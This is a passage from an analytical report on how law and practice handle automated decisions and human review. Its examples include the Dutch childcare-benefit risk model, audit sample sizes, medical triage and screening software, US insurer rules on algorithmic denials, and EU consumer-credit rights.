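| Limits on the selection | Regular reviews, with details largely secret | Criteria set in advance; no self-learning | Targeted and proportionate risk indicators |
| What the person can do | Use the free-text field; contest the assessment | Go to court | Appeal against a refusal |

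### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

Reviewing every flagged case does not make a selection lawful if the software chose people for the wrong reasons. The Dutch tax administration's benefits office used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The model's indicators included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the office had broken data protection law in three ways. It had kept data on the second nationalities of Dutch citizens long after it should have deleted them, and in 2018 its systems still held such data on about 1.4 million people. It had used applicants' nationality to search for organised fraud. It had also used nationality in the risk model, although it did not need it to assess the risk. The authority called the processing unlawful and discriminatory,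 and in December 2021 it fined the office €2.75 million.

The model was one part of a much larger scandal, in which the office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that many repay tens of thousands of euros. Harsh repayment rules caused much of the harm. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The authority's findings concerned the data the office used and whether it needed them, so human review was no defence, even if every official had assessed the selected files fairly. The findings did not depend on Article 22, and the authority did not object to machine selection as such.

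Some invented figures show why. Suppose 9,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch parents apply, and 2% of each group have made a serious error. The model selects 5% of the Dutch parents and 20% of the non-Dutch parents for review, and the reviewing officials never make a mistake.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications with errors | 180 | 20 |
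| Selected for review | 450 | 200 |
| Errors found | 9 | 4 |
| Correct applications under scrutiny | 441 | 196 |

Non-Dutch parents make up 10% of the applicants but 31% of those under review. A non-Dutch parent is four times as likely as a Dutch parent to have to produce invoices when she has done nothing wrong, and to face the consequences when she has made an error. Even perfect reviewers cannot correct this, because they see only the 650 selected files. If the office counted the errors it found, it would also find that non-Dutch parents made 31% of them, and might take this as support for the indicator.

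A law that authorises machine selection does not necessarily authorise every criterion. The ETIAS regulation expressly allows nationality as one element of a risk indicator, along with age range, sex, place of residence, education and occupation, but forbids indicators based solely on age or sex. Applicants and courts can at least see that the legislature made this choice and question whether it respects fundamental rights. The Dutch parents had no such rule to challenge. German taxpayers know that a statute authorises the software, but they cannot inspect the criteria it uses.

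A random sample would have helped expose the Dutch problem. In the invented example, it would have shown about the same error rate in both groups, even though the model flagged one group four times as often. When errors are rare, that comparison requires a larger sample than most people expect.

### How many errors an audit finds

Suppose a tax office's software closes 60,000 returns without an official reading them, and 0.2% of the assessments, or 120, are wrong. If officials then review a random 1% of the returns, or 600, they will find 1.2 errors on average.

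An audit of 600 randomly chosen assessments may well find no mistakes. Each assessment has a 0.998 chance of being correct, so the chance that all 600 are correct is 0.998^600, or about 30%. In nearly one year out of three, the office could truthfully announce that its audit had found no mistakes, even though 120 taxpayers had wrong assessments.

A sample with no errors puts a limit on the likely error rate. If the true rate is *p* and officials check *n* cases, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small rates, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. An office that finds no errors in 3,000 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, because a higher rate would produce at least one error in about 19 out of 20 such samples or more. If it finds no errors in 600 cases, it can only be 95% confident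 that the rate is below about 0.5%.

| Random sample from 60,000 | Errors found on average, if 120 exist | Chance of finding none | Error rate a clean sample rules out, with 95% confidence | The same limit as a number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (1%) | 1.2 | 30% | Above 0.5% | 300 |
| 1,500 (2.5%) | 3 | 5% | Above 0.2% | 120 |
| 3,000 (5%) | 6 | About 0.2% | Above 0.1% | 60 |
| 6,000 (10%) | 12 | Under 0.001% | Above 0.05% | 30 |

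Finding a single error in 600 sampled returns is hardly more informative. The best estimate is 100 errors among the 60,000 returns, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 560. Chance could easily account for a fall from two errors last year to one this year, which an office might report as a 50% improvement.

The number of cases in the sample matters much more than the percentage. A 1% sample of 600,000 returns would contain 6,000 cases and give a precise estimate, while 1% of 6,000 would contain only 60 and be nearly useless for errors this rare. A law that required every office to check 1% would require too few checks from small offices and perhaps too many from large ones. The German code's "sufficient number" is vague, but it lets an office calculate the sample size from the error rate it needs to detect. At half an hour per return, a sample of 3,000 would take 1,500 hours,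 roughly one official's working year.

Offices can find more errors with the same number of checks if they know where errors are likely. Suppose 6,000 of the 60,000 returns only just missed selection, and they contain half of the 120 errors. If officials check 300 of these and 300 of the rest, they find 3.3 errors on average, instead of the 1.2 they would find in 600 returns chosen at random, and the chance of finding none falls from 30% to under 4%. They must then weight the two groups by size when they estimate the overall rate. They still need the second 300 because they can't estimate the error rate among the 54,000 returns that the software rated safe by checking only near misses.

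The office can also combine small samples over time. At 600 reviews a month, it would have 3,000 after five months, but it can combine them only if the software and the mix of cases stay much the same. If the office changes the risk rules in the third month, the reviews from the first two months apply to a system it no longer uses. If the software keeps rewriting its own criteria, the office might never collect enough cases to judge any one version.

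These figures assume that officials recognise every error they see. If they miss one in five, finding no errors in a sample of 3,000 rules out only error rates above about 0.125%. Even if officials caught every error in a sample of that size, they would correct only about six of the 120 wrong assessments, unless those six led them to a common cause. The ICO's objection to spot checks therefore still applies.

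The auditor also needs a way to establish the right answer. For a tax return, she can ask for receipts. For an ETIAS approval, she could check whether the system missed a database entry, but she could hardly find out whether a traveller with no entry was dangerous. If she found no errors in a sample of approvals, she would know that the software had followed its rules, but not whether those rules would send the right travellers to an official.

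## Medicine: which patients and scans a clinician must see

A missed cancer keeps growing, so hospitals are more likely than border agencies to learn that software wrongly cleared someone, but by then the patient may no longer be curable. Medical rules therefore depend heavily on what the software does with a case. Regulators readily accept software that only changes the order in which doctors read scans. They disagree about software that sends patients home without a clinician reviewing the case, and several US states now forbid software from refusing treatment.

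### Moving urgent scans up the queue

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a category for software that only changes the order in which scans are read in February 2018, when it authorised ContaCT, a product from Viz.ai. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) added the category to federal regulations. Such software analyses scans and notifies clinicians when one looks urgent. It "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and the ordinary procedure remains the default for every case, so a radiologist still reads the scans that the software does not flag.

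The software may not mark where on the image it found something. One product looks for neck fractures, and its alert shows a small, low-quality preview without annotations, according to a clearance record in the database of Innolitics, a software consultancy. The doctor has to open the original scan to find out whether the neck is broken.

A doctor may eventually read a scan, but too late. The FDA's list of risks includes the possibility that an alert for one patient delays the reading of other patients' scans. Suppose each scan takes five minutes to read, and a man with a small brain bleed is twentieth in the queue, so he would wait 95 minutes. The software misses his bleed and flags eight scans behind his, which moves them ahead of him. He now waits 135 minutes, 40 more than without the software.

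Manufacturers must show through testing that their software provides effective triage, for example by shortening the time before doctors review flagged scans. The tests must also include enough cases from important groups of patients. But such tests mainly measure the benefit to flagged patients, and the regulation does not limit how long other patients may wait. A hospital can set its own limit by moving any scan to the front of the queue after, say, two hours.

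The FDA has received a petition to exempt some triage software from premarket notification, which requires a manufacturer to submit evidence before selling a device (FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification*). An exemption would reduce advance checks, but it would not let the software drop scans from the queue, because software that did so would no longer fit the device category.

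### Cervical smears that nobody has to read

On 5 May 1998, twenty years before ContaCT, the FDA approved a machine that did remove cases from the queue. NeoPath's AutoPap scored smear slides by how likely they were to contain abnormal cells. The FDA's advisory panel had rejected it for this use in September 1996, and NeoPath returned with data from about 31,500 slides, according to Citeline's *In Brief*. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reported that, in a study at five laboratories, AutoPap missed fewer cases and raised fewer false alarms than standard practice at the time.

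The approval record, listed in a device database as *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, allows the machine to classify up to 25% of the slides it processes as needing no further review. The machine must also select at least 15% for a second manual review, and laboratories may not use it on slides they have designated "high risk".

Of 10,000 slides, up to 2,500 go unread and at least 1,500 get a second reading. Leaving aside other quality checks, staff do about 9,000 readings instead of 10,000. The machine saves some work, but it mostly shifts staff attention from the safest slides to the most doubtful ones. A laboratory that is short of staff is not allowed to leave half its slides unread, whereas the lender in the running example can automate more refusals whenever reviews become more expensive.

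AutoPap's successor, FocalPoint, has the same approval number (FDA, *Class 3 Device Recall BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler*, 2018). Its manufacturer, BD, still advertises the option of leaving up to 25% of slides unread. England's screening programme adopted the machine more cautiously, under rules set out in *Implementation of 'No Further Review' (NFR) using the BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler* (Denton, Nuttall and colleagues, 2013). Slides in the "No Further Review" group skipped the full manual screen, but staff still had to give each one a rapid review, so a person looked at every slide.

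With a fixed threshold, a score that is safe in one population may not be safe in another. The English rules therefore also required each laboratory to calibrate the machine on at least 1,000 consecutive slides of its own, and the manufacturer repeated this every month. Laboratories had to mix samples from different clinics at random and ask for an urgent recalibration if publicity suddenly brought in many younger women at high risk.

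When more than 25% of a batch scored below the threshold, the machine released only the lowest-scoring quarter. In a batch of 200 slides with 60 below the threshold, it would release 50 and send the other 10 for a full screen. This cap oddly makes one woman's review depend on the scores of the other women in her batch, but it also serves as a warning, because an unusual number of low scores may mean that the machine has drifted.

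The National Health Service (NHS) withdrew the guide in January 2020, after England had moved to testing samples first for the virus that causes most cervical cancers. A newer US product, the Genius system, selects cells instead of slides. According to the FDA, it displays suspicious cells in a gallery beside the image of the whole sample, for a person to review and interpret. A person reviews every slide but may look closely at only a few of its cells.

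### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment usually prevents. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to read photographs of the retina in ordinary clinics without a physician reviewing them. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. In a trial of 900 patients, it detected 87.2% of people with the retinal disease (its *sensitivity*) and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without it (its *specificity*).

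Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes use the system, and 100 of them have damage that needs a specialist. The system refers 87 of these and misses 13. It also refers 84 people unnecessarily. No clinician reads the photographs of the remaining 829 people, including the 13 missed patients.

Whether 13 missed patients are too many depends on what care patients would otherwise have received. Many people with diabetes never see an eye specialist, because specialists are scarce and patients do not always get or follow up a referral. Among people who would not have been examined at all, the system finds 87 cases that would have gone unnoticed. It may still be worse than existing care for people who already have good access to a specialist.

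Later products have different trade-offs. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings* reports a sensitivity of about 96% and a specificity of 88% for EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020. Among the same 1,000 people, it would miss about four cases and refer 108 people unnecessarily.

The manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability for the system's readings, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. It should be more common, because when no clinician has read an image, a patient who goes blind may struggle to establish who was responsible. A manufacturer that pays for missed cases also has a reason to set its threshold cautiously.

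In England, a trained grader still looks at every set of photographs, a second grader looks at those that show damage or are hard to read, and a third settles disagreements. The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) states that the committee does not currently recommend automated grading. The committee's latest evidence review found that some programs perform as well as the first human grader and could be tested in NHS services. The committee took comments on the review until 3 August 2026. Scotland has used a simpler, rules-based program since 2011.

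Most of the programs in the review matched human graders at finding severe disease but were worse at recognising healthy eyes. This weakness is safe but leaves graders with more work, because the software is meant to screen out healthy eyes and each one it fails to recognise goes back to a person. The review also found that some programs may perform differently depending on a patient's ethnicity or age, which is a more serious concern because the difference may not show up in an average.

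### Discharging skin patients without a dermatologist

The NHS has gone further with skin cancer. UK dermatology services receive about 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected cancer, but only 6% of those turn out to be cancer. Meanwhile, people with painful conditions such as severe psoriasis wait longer for an appointment.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) considers software called DERM as a way to shorten the queue. After a GP refers a patient, staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. If DERM classifies it as benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway and receives the result with advice on when to seek help again. If DERM suspects cancer or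 pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case remotely. Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, says in *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* that the device is authorised to make clinical decisions on skin cancer "without oversight".

Two studies compared DERM on its own with dermatologists.

| Comparison | Cancers detected: DERM | Cancers detected: dermatologists | Non-cancers cleared: DERM | Non-cancers cleared: dermatologists |
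|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists working from images | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Dermatologists seeing patients in person | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |

NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM is less sensitive than dermatologists, but neither study tested whether the two are equivalent. In the first study, the 95% confidence interval for DERM's sensitivity was 84.7% to 98.1%, so the results are compatible with DERM missing about 15% of cancers. Records from NHS services are more reassuring, as DERM detected 97% of cancers and 95% of melanomas. The records cover 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 were assessed with a recent version of the software and had a known outcome.

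A second reading by a clinician finds more cancers. NICE's external assessors estimated that it could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. But the second reading also undoes much of the saving. At two NHS trusts, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed.

In a rough calculation, DERM assesses 1,000 lesions, 60 of them cancers. If it detects 95% of the cancers and clears 42% of the other lesions (the figure in the company's economic model), it discharges 398 patients, three of whom have cancer. If clinicians check all 398 and overturn 40% of the discharges, they call back about 159 people and find roughly two of the three cancers. At the £8.20 that NICE gives for a remote review, the checks cost about £3,300, or £1,800 for each extra cancer found.

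The second reading seems good value at that price, even after paying for the extra NHS appointments. Staffing is the harder constraint. England had 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 full-time vacancies, according to one national report. Time that dermatologists spend checking moles that are almost all harmless leaves them less time to treat other patients, and NICE's committee did not know how much time DERM would free overall.

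NICE recommended using DERM for three years while the company and the NHS gather evidence. Its committee had at first proposed only more research. After objections, a panel concluded that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early decisions, and that the framework would have led to a conditional recommendation. NICE therefore changed its position more because of procedure than because of new findings about accuracy. It reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and kept the recommendations unchanged.

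The conditions include regular monitoring and a clinician's review for every patient with black or brown skin. DERM had missed no cancers in this group, but the numbers were small. If it had missed none of 30 cancers, for example, its true miss rate could still have been about 10%. A clinician reviews these patients because there is little evidence about them, regardless of the software's confidence in each case. A lender could apply the same principle to types of applicants that are rare in its model's data.

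NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* says that patients should give informed consent, and that a new site should consider starting with second readings before moving to autonomous use. NHS England expects DERM to discharge about 30% of cases. At that rate, if the NHS had used DERM for all of the more than 650,000 urgent referrals in 2023/24, about 195,000 people would have been discharged without a dermatologist looking at their lesion.

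### X-rays, mammograms and the limits of a device's approval

In Great Britain, rules on medical radiation affect who may interpret an X-ray, but they do not apply to a photograph of a mole. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require the employer to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each exposure. The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* accepts software as support for that evaluation but states that the software "cannot be used autonomously". The NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, a page for developers, also reserves responsibility for the evaluation to trained human operators.

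The person who evaluates a scan need not be a radiologist. Healthcare Inspectorate Wales (2026) defines clinical evaluation as interpreting the information from an exposure, "including the outcome and implications". It allows the clinician who requested the image to do the evaluation if their employer has formally entitled them to act as an operator.

A British hospital may therefore use software to put likely fractures first, but not to sign off normal-looking X-rays without a human reading them. The rule depends on whether a scan uses radiation rather than on the danger of a missed diagnosis, since a missed melanoma can be as deadly as a missed lung tumour. Radiation carries a small risk, and a patient who takes that risk should get a proper interpretation in return. Accurate software might also provide one, so this argument supports checking the quality of the reading more than it supports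 requiring a human reader. The guidance is not binding, and only a court could settle the point.

The EU has cleared at least one product that British guidance would not let hospitals use autonomously. *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*, a copy of a 2022 report from The Verge, describes the clearance of ChestLink, which reads chest X-rays without a radiologist. But clearing a device does not settle who must evaluate an exposure. EU directive 2013/59/Euratom, which the British regulations implement, makes a practitioner responsible for medical exposures, including the clinical evaluation of the outcome. A hospital could argue that a radiologist can take responsibility for a system without opening each image, while a stricter national authority could reply that nobody can evaluate an image they have not seen.

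US federal regulations require a qualified physician to interpret each mammogram and to be named in the report. Germany's screening programme requires two doctors to read each one independently. In Sweden's MASAI trial, software decided whether one radiologist or two should read a mammogram. This reduced readings by 44%, and a radiologist still read every mammogram. US law would allow that arrangement, but Germany's double-reading rules would not.

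Even without such laws, a hospital is limited by what the manufacturer designed the product to do. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer states the device's intended purpose and must have clinical evidence for it. If a hospital buys software that prioritises scans and uses it to close the low-priority ones, nobody has shown that it is safe for that use. The hospital may also take on the manufacturer's legal duties, because Article 16 imposes them on anyone who changes a device's intended purpose.

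In 2026 some of the most prominent US products moved towards drafting the radiologist's report instead of replacing the radiologist. Hall (2026) reported in June that the FDA had given a Breakthrough Device Designation to First Read, which drafts reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to approve. The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit sales. A news item circulated that month by the Connecticut Hospital Association (2026) said that the FDA had authorised no such drafting tool, though radiology practices were using them in research. A radiologist who approves hundreds of drafts a day satisfies a rule that a physician must sign, but she may be reviewing little more than the text the machine wrote.

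British rules may change too. The MHRA, which regulates medicines and devices in the UK, has published the recommendations of the *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*. They include a staged rollout of new tools, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, as MLex (2026) reported in September. NICE and NHS England already require something similar to a staged rollout for DERM.

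### How the AI Act applies to medical devices

The EU's AI Act will add human-oversight duties to device law. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. Software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment generally needs such an assessment, so most systems that read smears, scans and skin lesions will be high-risk. From 2 August 2028, Article 14 will apply to their manufacturers and Article 26 to the hospitals that use them.

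Regular sampling and a good recall system may be enough for eye screening to satisfy Article 14. The disease usually progresses slowly and the programme can call patients back if it discovers a fault, whereas stroke triage leaves no time for sampling or recall.

These duties may never apply to medical devices in that form. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of device law that would move them to a part of the AI Act's list of regulated products to which most of the Act does not apply directly. Articles 14 and 26 would then affect devices only to the extent that later rules under device law adopted their requirements. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed on the reform.

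Manufacturers have a fair complaint about the present plan. Device law already requires them to manage risks and provide clinical evidence, so they would have to document much of this twice. But device law focuses on the product and has no close equivalent of the hospital's duties under Article 26. If the reform goes ahead, legislators should keep those duties. The full Act might still apply to software for triaging emergency patients, because the Act also lists it separately as a high-risk use.

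### Patients whom nobody reviews and the rule on health data

Neither device approval nor the AI Act allows a hospital to make solely automated decisions about patients. Such decisions use health data, so the stricter rule for special category data applies whenever the effect on the patient is significant. Discharge from a cancer pathway should count as a significant effect, since a patient with an undetected melanoma may lose months of treatment.

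Explicit consent is the most promising legal ground for DERM. For a UK patient, consent may have to cover her age and medical history as well as the photographs. A form that says only that "AI may support your care" would not be enough. She must also have a real choice. If patients who decline see a dermatologist within the same 28-day target, her consent is probably valid. If they have to wait four months, she may be agreeing to the software only because she fears the delay.

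It would be awkward for a national eye-screening programme to collect explicit consent from everyone with diabetes and run a human service for those who refuse. The programme could instead rely on the exception for a substantial public interest, but the NHS's general duty to provide care would probably not be a specific enough legal basis.

Reordering scans in an emergency is the hardest use to fit into this rule, although it seems the mildest. The GDPR lets hospitals use health data to provide care or to save the life of someone who cannot consent. But neither ground is enough under Article 22 for a solely automated decision based on those data, and an unconscious stroke patient cannot give explicit consent. The ICO's hospital example suggests that triage by urgency can be a solely automated decision of this kind.

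If no law authorises the practice, a hospital can either keep waits so short that a patient's place in the queue has no significant effect, or have a trained member of staff check the order and change it where necessary. Checking 200 scans a day at 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes. Thirty seconds is too short to diagnose anyone, but it may be enough to notice that a patient with an urgent symptom, such as being unable to move an arm, has been placed too low in the queue.

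### Refusing to pay for treatment

American law is strictest about software when an insurer uses it to refuse care. US health insurers often require approval before a treatment and decide whether it is medically necessary. Software can approve a routine request in seconds, but under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the matter may decide that, after considering the patient's history and the requesting provider's recommendation.

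The law probably allows insurers to automate approvals, because its ban on software mentions only outcomes that harm the patient. Read literally, though, the requirement that a professional determine medical necessity might cover approvals too. Automatic approval is also safer here than in lending, because a clinician has already examined the patient and requested the treatment, whereas nobody has assessed a loan applicant before the model does.

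A similar federal rule applies to Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers cover older and disabled people at public expense. If an insurer expects to refuse all or part of a request on medical grounds, a physician or other health professional with suitable expertise must review the request before the insurer issues its decision. In guidance from February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare accepted that algorithms may assist. However, the insurer must look at the patient's actual condition, and may not end her care in a nursing facility merely because an algorithm predicted that she would have recovered by then.

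Other states have followed California, with differences in wording that matter for machine triage.

| State law | In force since | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse determination, "wholly or partly" |
| Maryland, HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | January 2026 | An algorithm may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care |
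| Arizona, HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial individually and use independent judgment |

Nebraska's law has the same weakness as the phrase "solely automated" in the GDPR, because an insurer may be able to comply by adding a reviewer who contributes little. Under Texas's much stricter wording, a patient could argue that the system partly made the decision if a doctor refused a request largely because of a score. Arizona's law sets a standard for the doctor without mentioning the technology, so it also applies to a doctor who copies a colleague's conclusion without thinking.

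That standard addresses a real problem. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a system that matched diagnoses with treatments. Cigna disputed the report and said the system dealt with payment for care that patients had already received. A doctor had signed every refusal, so a rule requiring only a physician's signature would not have prevented them.

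Proper review is practical if the software approves most requests. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 requests a year and its system approves 80,000. Reviewing the other 20,000 for ten minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, roughly a year's work for two doctors. At 1.2 seconds each, one doctor could review them all in under seven hours.

The ban on delay is harder to apply. Any system that approves some requests at once and sends others to a doctor makes the second group wait. If that wait counted as delay by software, California would have prohibited the division of work that the rest of its law appears to allow. A court would more sensibly find a breach where the software's flag caused the insurer to miss the deadlines it already has to meet for human review.

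These laws also cover only refusals based on medical necessity, so software may still reject a request because the policy excludes the treatment or a form is incomplete. State insurance laws generally do not bind employers that pay for their workers' care directly instead of buying insurance. Most Americans with employer health coverage are in such plans, so these laws do not guarantee them that a doctor will look at a request before the plan refuses it.

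## Finance: credit decisions and money-laundering checks

In California, a clinician must make an insurer's decision to refuse treatment, but no comparable EU rule requires a loan officer to make the decision to refuse a loan. EU credit law instead lets the applicant request human intervention afterwards. From July 2027, EU money-laundering rules will require human intervention in some automated decisions about customers, even if nobody asks for it.

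### Who can demand a person under the Consumer Credit Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Consumer Credit Directive, requires lenders to assess thoroughly whether an applicant can repay. Under Article 18(8), a consumer has a right to human intervention where that assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". She can:

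- obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- give the lender her own point of view;
- request a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to solely automated decisions, whereas the word "involves" covers any assessment in which software played a part. Muller, in slides for the European consumer group BEUC, describes this scope as broader than the GDPR's.

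If the lender in the running example operates in the EU, all 10,000 applicants have the right under Article 18(8). That includes the 2,500 whom the system refused and the 1,500 in the uncertain band, even if an officer read every page of their files. It also includes the 6,000 approved applicants, because the article does not mention refusal. One of them might ask why the lender offered her £5,000 when she had applied for £8,000. This right does not depend on how heavily an officer relied on the score, or on whether a court would judge the process as a whole or person by person.

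How the law applies is less certain when a lender uses scores only to order the files. If the lender hides the scores from its officers, it can fairly argue that the assessment itself involves no automated processing, but that argument is hard to defend if the officers see them.

### What the lender must do

A lender that rejects an application must inform the applicant without delay. Where applicable, Article 18(9) also requires the lender to tell her that the assessment is based on automated processing, that she has a right to "human assessment", and how to contest the decision.

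Article 18(8) separately requires lenders to inform consumers of the right, so a lender would be unwise to leave the notice out of refusal letters to people in the uncertain band. "Based on" is narrower than "involves", and the officer's judgment was arguably the basis for refusing them, but that doesn't remove the separate duty. Putting the same paragraph in every refusal letter takes almost no effort.

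A lender would have a weak case for refusing a consumer's request for a review under the directive. The directive lets the consumer "request and obtain" an explanation but only "request" a review. However, the same paragraph entitles her to request and obtain human intervention, which includes the review, so running the file through a second program would not be enough.

Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and no standard for the reviewer. An officer could enter the same data again, get the same score and confirm the refusal. In *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*, Guillem Izquierdo doubts that the safeguards will do much for consumers. That doubt is reasonable, though national courts could apply the data protection authorities' tests and ask whether the officer had the authority, competence and information to reach a different result.

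The wider scope should not cost the lender much. On the earlier assumptions, 150 of the 2,500 automatically refused applicants ask for a review, at a total cost of £30,000. If officers also refuse 600 people in the uncertain band and the same 6% of them ask, the lender has 36 more files to review, which adds £7,200. It would be sensible to give those files to an officer who did not make the original decision, although the directive does not require this.

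A lender that offers reviews still needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR to refuse applications automatically. Article 18 of the directive does not itself authorise automated refusals, though a lender might argue that it does because the drafters plainly expected lenders to use software. The article regulates assessments that involve software, including those in which an officer decides, and nothing in it permits a lender to decide without one.

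### Limits on the data and on second thoughts

Article 18 also restricts the information the model may use. Lenders may not use special category data to assess creditworthiness, or treat social networks as an external source of information. They also may not base the assessment solely on the applicant's credit history, so a lender that bought scores from another company and refused everyone below a cutoff would risk breaching this rule if the scores reflected only past borrowing.

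The directive provides that the information "shall not" include special category data, which is stricter than the "does not have to include" in the European Parliament's summary. In the earlier example of bank statements showing payments to a fertility clinic or a church, the GDPR left open the possibility of explicit consent. Article 18 has no such exception, so the lender needs to remove these payments before the statements reach the model. Filtering out a few obvious names will not be enough because, as Muller warns, account data can also reveal political opinions and sexual orientation.

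Under Article 18(7), a lender may not cancel a loan agreement, or change it to the borrower's detriment, on the grounds that the lender assessed her creditworthiness incorrectly, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information. If a lender automates 6,000 approvals and checks a sample a week later, it may find that its model ignored other debts, but it is still bound by the loans it has made. A check intended to stop bad loans therefore has to come before the agreement.

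### Sixteen countries behind schedule

Member states had to adopt national laws implementing CCD II by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023). Most missed the 2025 deadline. CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* lists 23 countries that received formal notices from the European Commission in January 2026.

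On 1 October the Commission moved to the next stage against 16 of them, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026). They were Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Spain. The Commission gave them two months to comply. After that, it can take any country that has not done so to the Court of Justice and ask for financial penalties.

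The delay matters to borrowers because a directive binds member states, and a consumer generally cannot enforce it directly against a private lender. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot create a right that national law leaves no room for. A refused applicant in Dublin may therefore have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR until Ireland finishes transposing the directive. An applicant in Berlin should be able to use the new right, since Germany was no longer on the Commission's list in October.

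The directive covers loans of up to €100,000 and many "buy now, pay later" offers, but not mortgages. Loans that predate 20 November mostly stay under the old rules. Italy published its decree in January 2026 but allows an adaptation period that may depend on further rules from the Bank of Italy, according to Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU*, written two days after the rules began to apply.

### The Hamburg credit-card fine

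In 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company that had not adequately explained its automated credit refusals. According to the commissioner's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company had automatically rejected credit-card applications from several customers with good credit. When the customers asked why, it did not adequately meet its duties to inform them and give them access to their data. Those duties include providing meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision.

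The company accepted a fine of €492,000. The fine was lower because the company cooperated and made considerable efforts to improve how it handled such requests. The commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, said that anyone who lets software decide about people must be able to explain the main reasons in a way those people can understand.

The commissioner's published reasons for the fine concern the explanations, and the commissioner announced no finding that the automatic refusals were themselves unlawful. Austria's data protection authority had taken a stricter position five days earlier. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, the authority held that the credit agency KSV1870 had made prohibited automated decisions by calculating risk indicators and sending them to an energy supplier, which then rejected a customer. The authority immediately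 restricted the processing and ordered both companies to disclose more.

An EU lender needs different precautions for the two cases. Better refusal letters would have helped the Hamburg company but not KSV1870, because the Austrian objection, which follows the logic of SCHUFA, was to the automated decision.

### Reasons without a reviewer in the United States

US law requires lenders to explain refusals but gives the applicant no right to a human reviewer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses her must state the specific main reasons or tell her she can ask for them within 60 days. It may not say only that she failed to reach a qualifying score. These duties apply whether software or a loan officer made the decision.

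| | GDPR, Article 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing | Any refusal of credit, by software or a person |
| Does the lender need a special legal ground to automate? | Yes, one of three gateways | The directive adds none | No |
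| Are reasons due without a request? | No | No, but the refusal notice must mention the right to human assessment | Yes, or a notice of the right to ask for them |
| Can the applicant insist on a person? | Yes, if the lender relies on contract or consent | Yes | No |

Suppose an applicant scores 0.37 because of a missed payment. If the payment record is wrong, the American approach may work well, and it doesn't require a loan officer's involvement. The letter cites her payment history, she disputes the record with the credit agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and the corrected data should improve her score when she applies again.

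The record might also be accurate but misleading, for example if she missed the payment while she was in hospital and paid everything a month later. She would then have no error to dispute, and the same model would probably refuse her again. A person could take her explanation into account, so the European right is worth more in this case.

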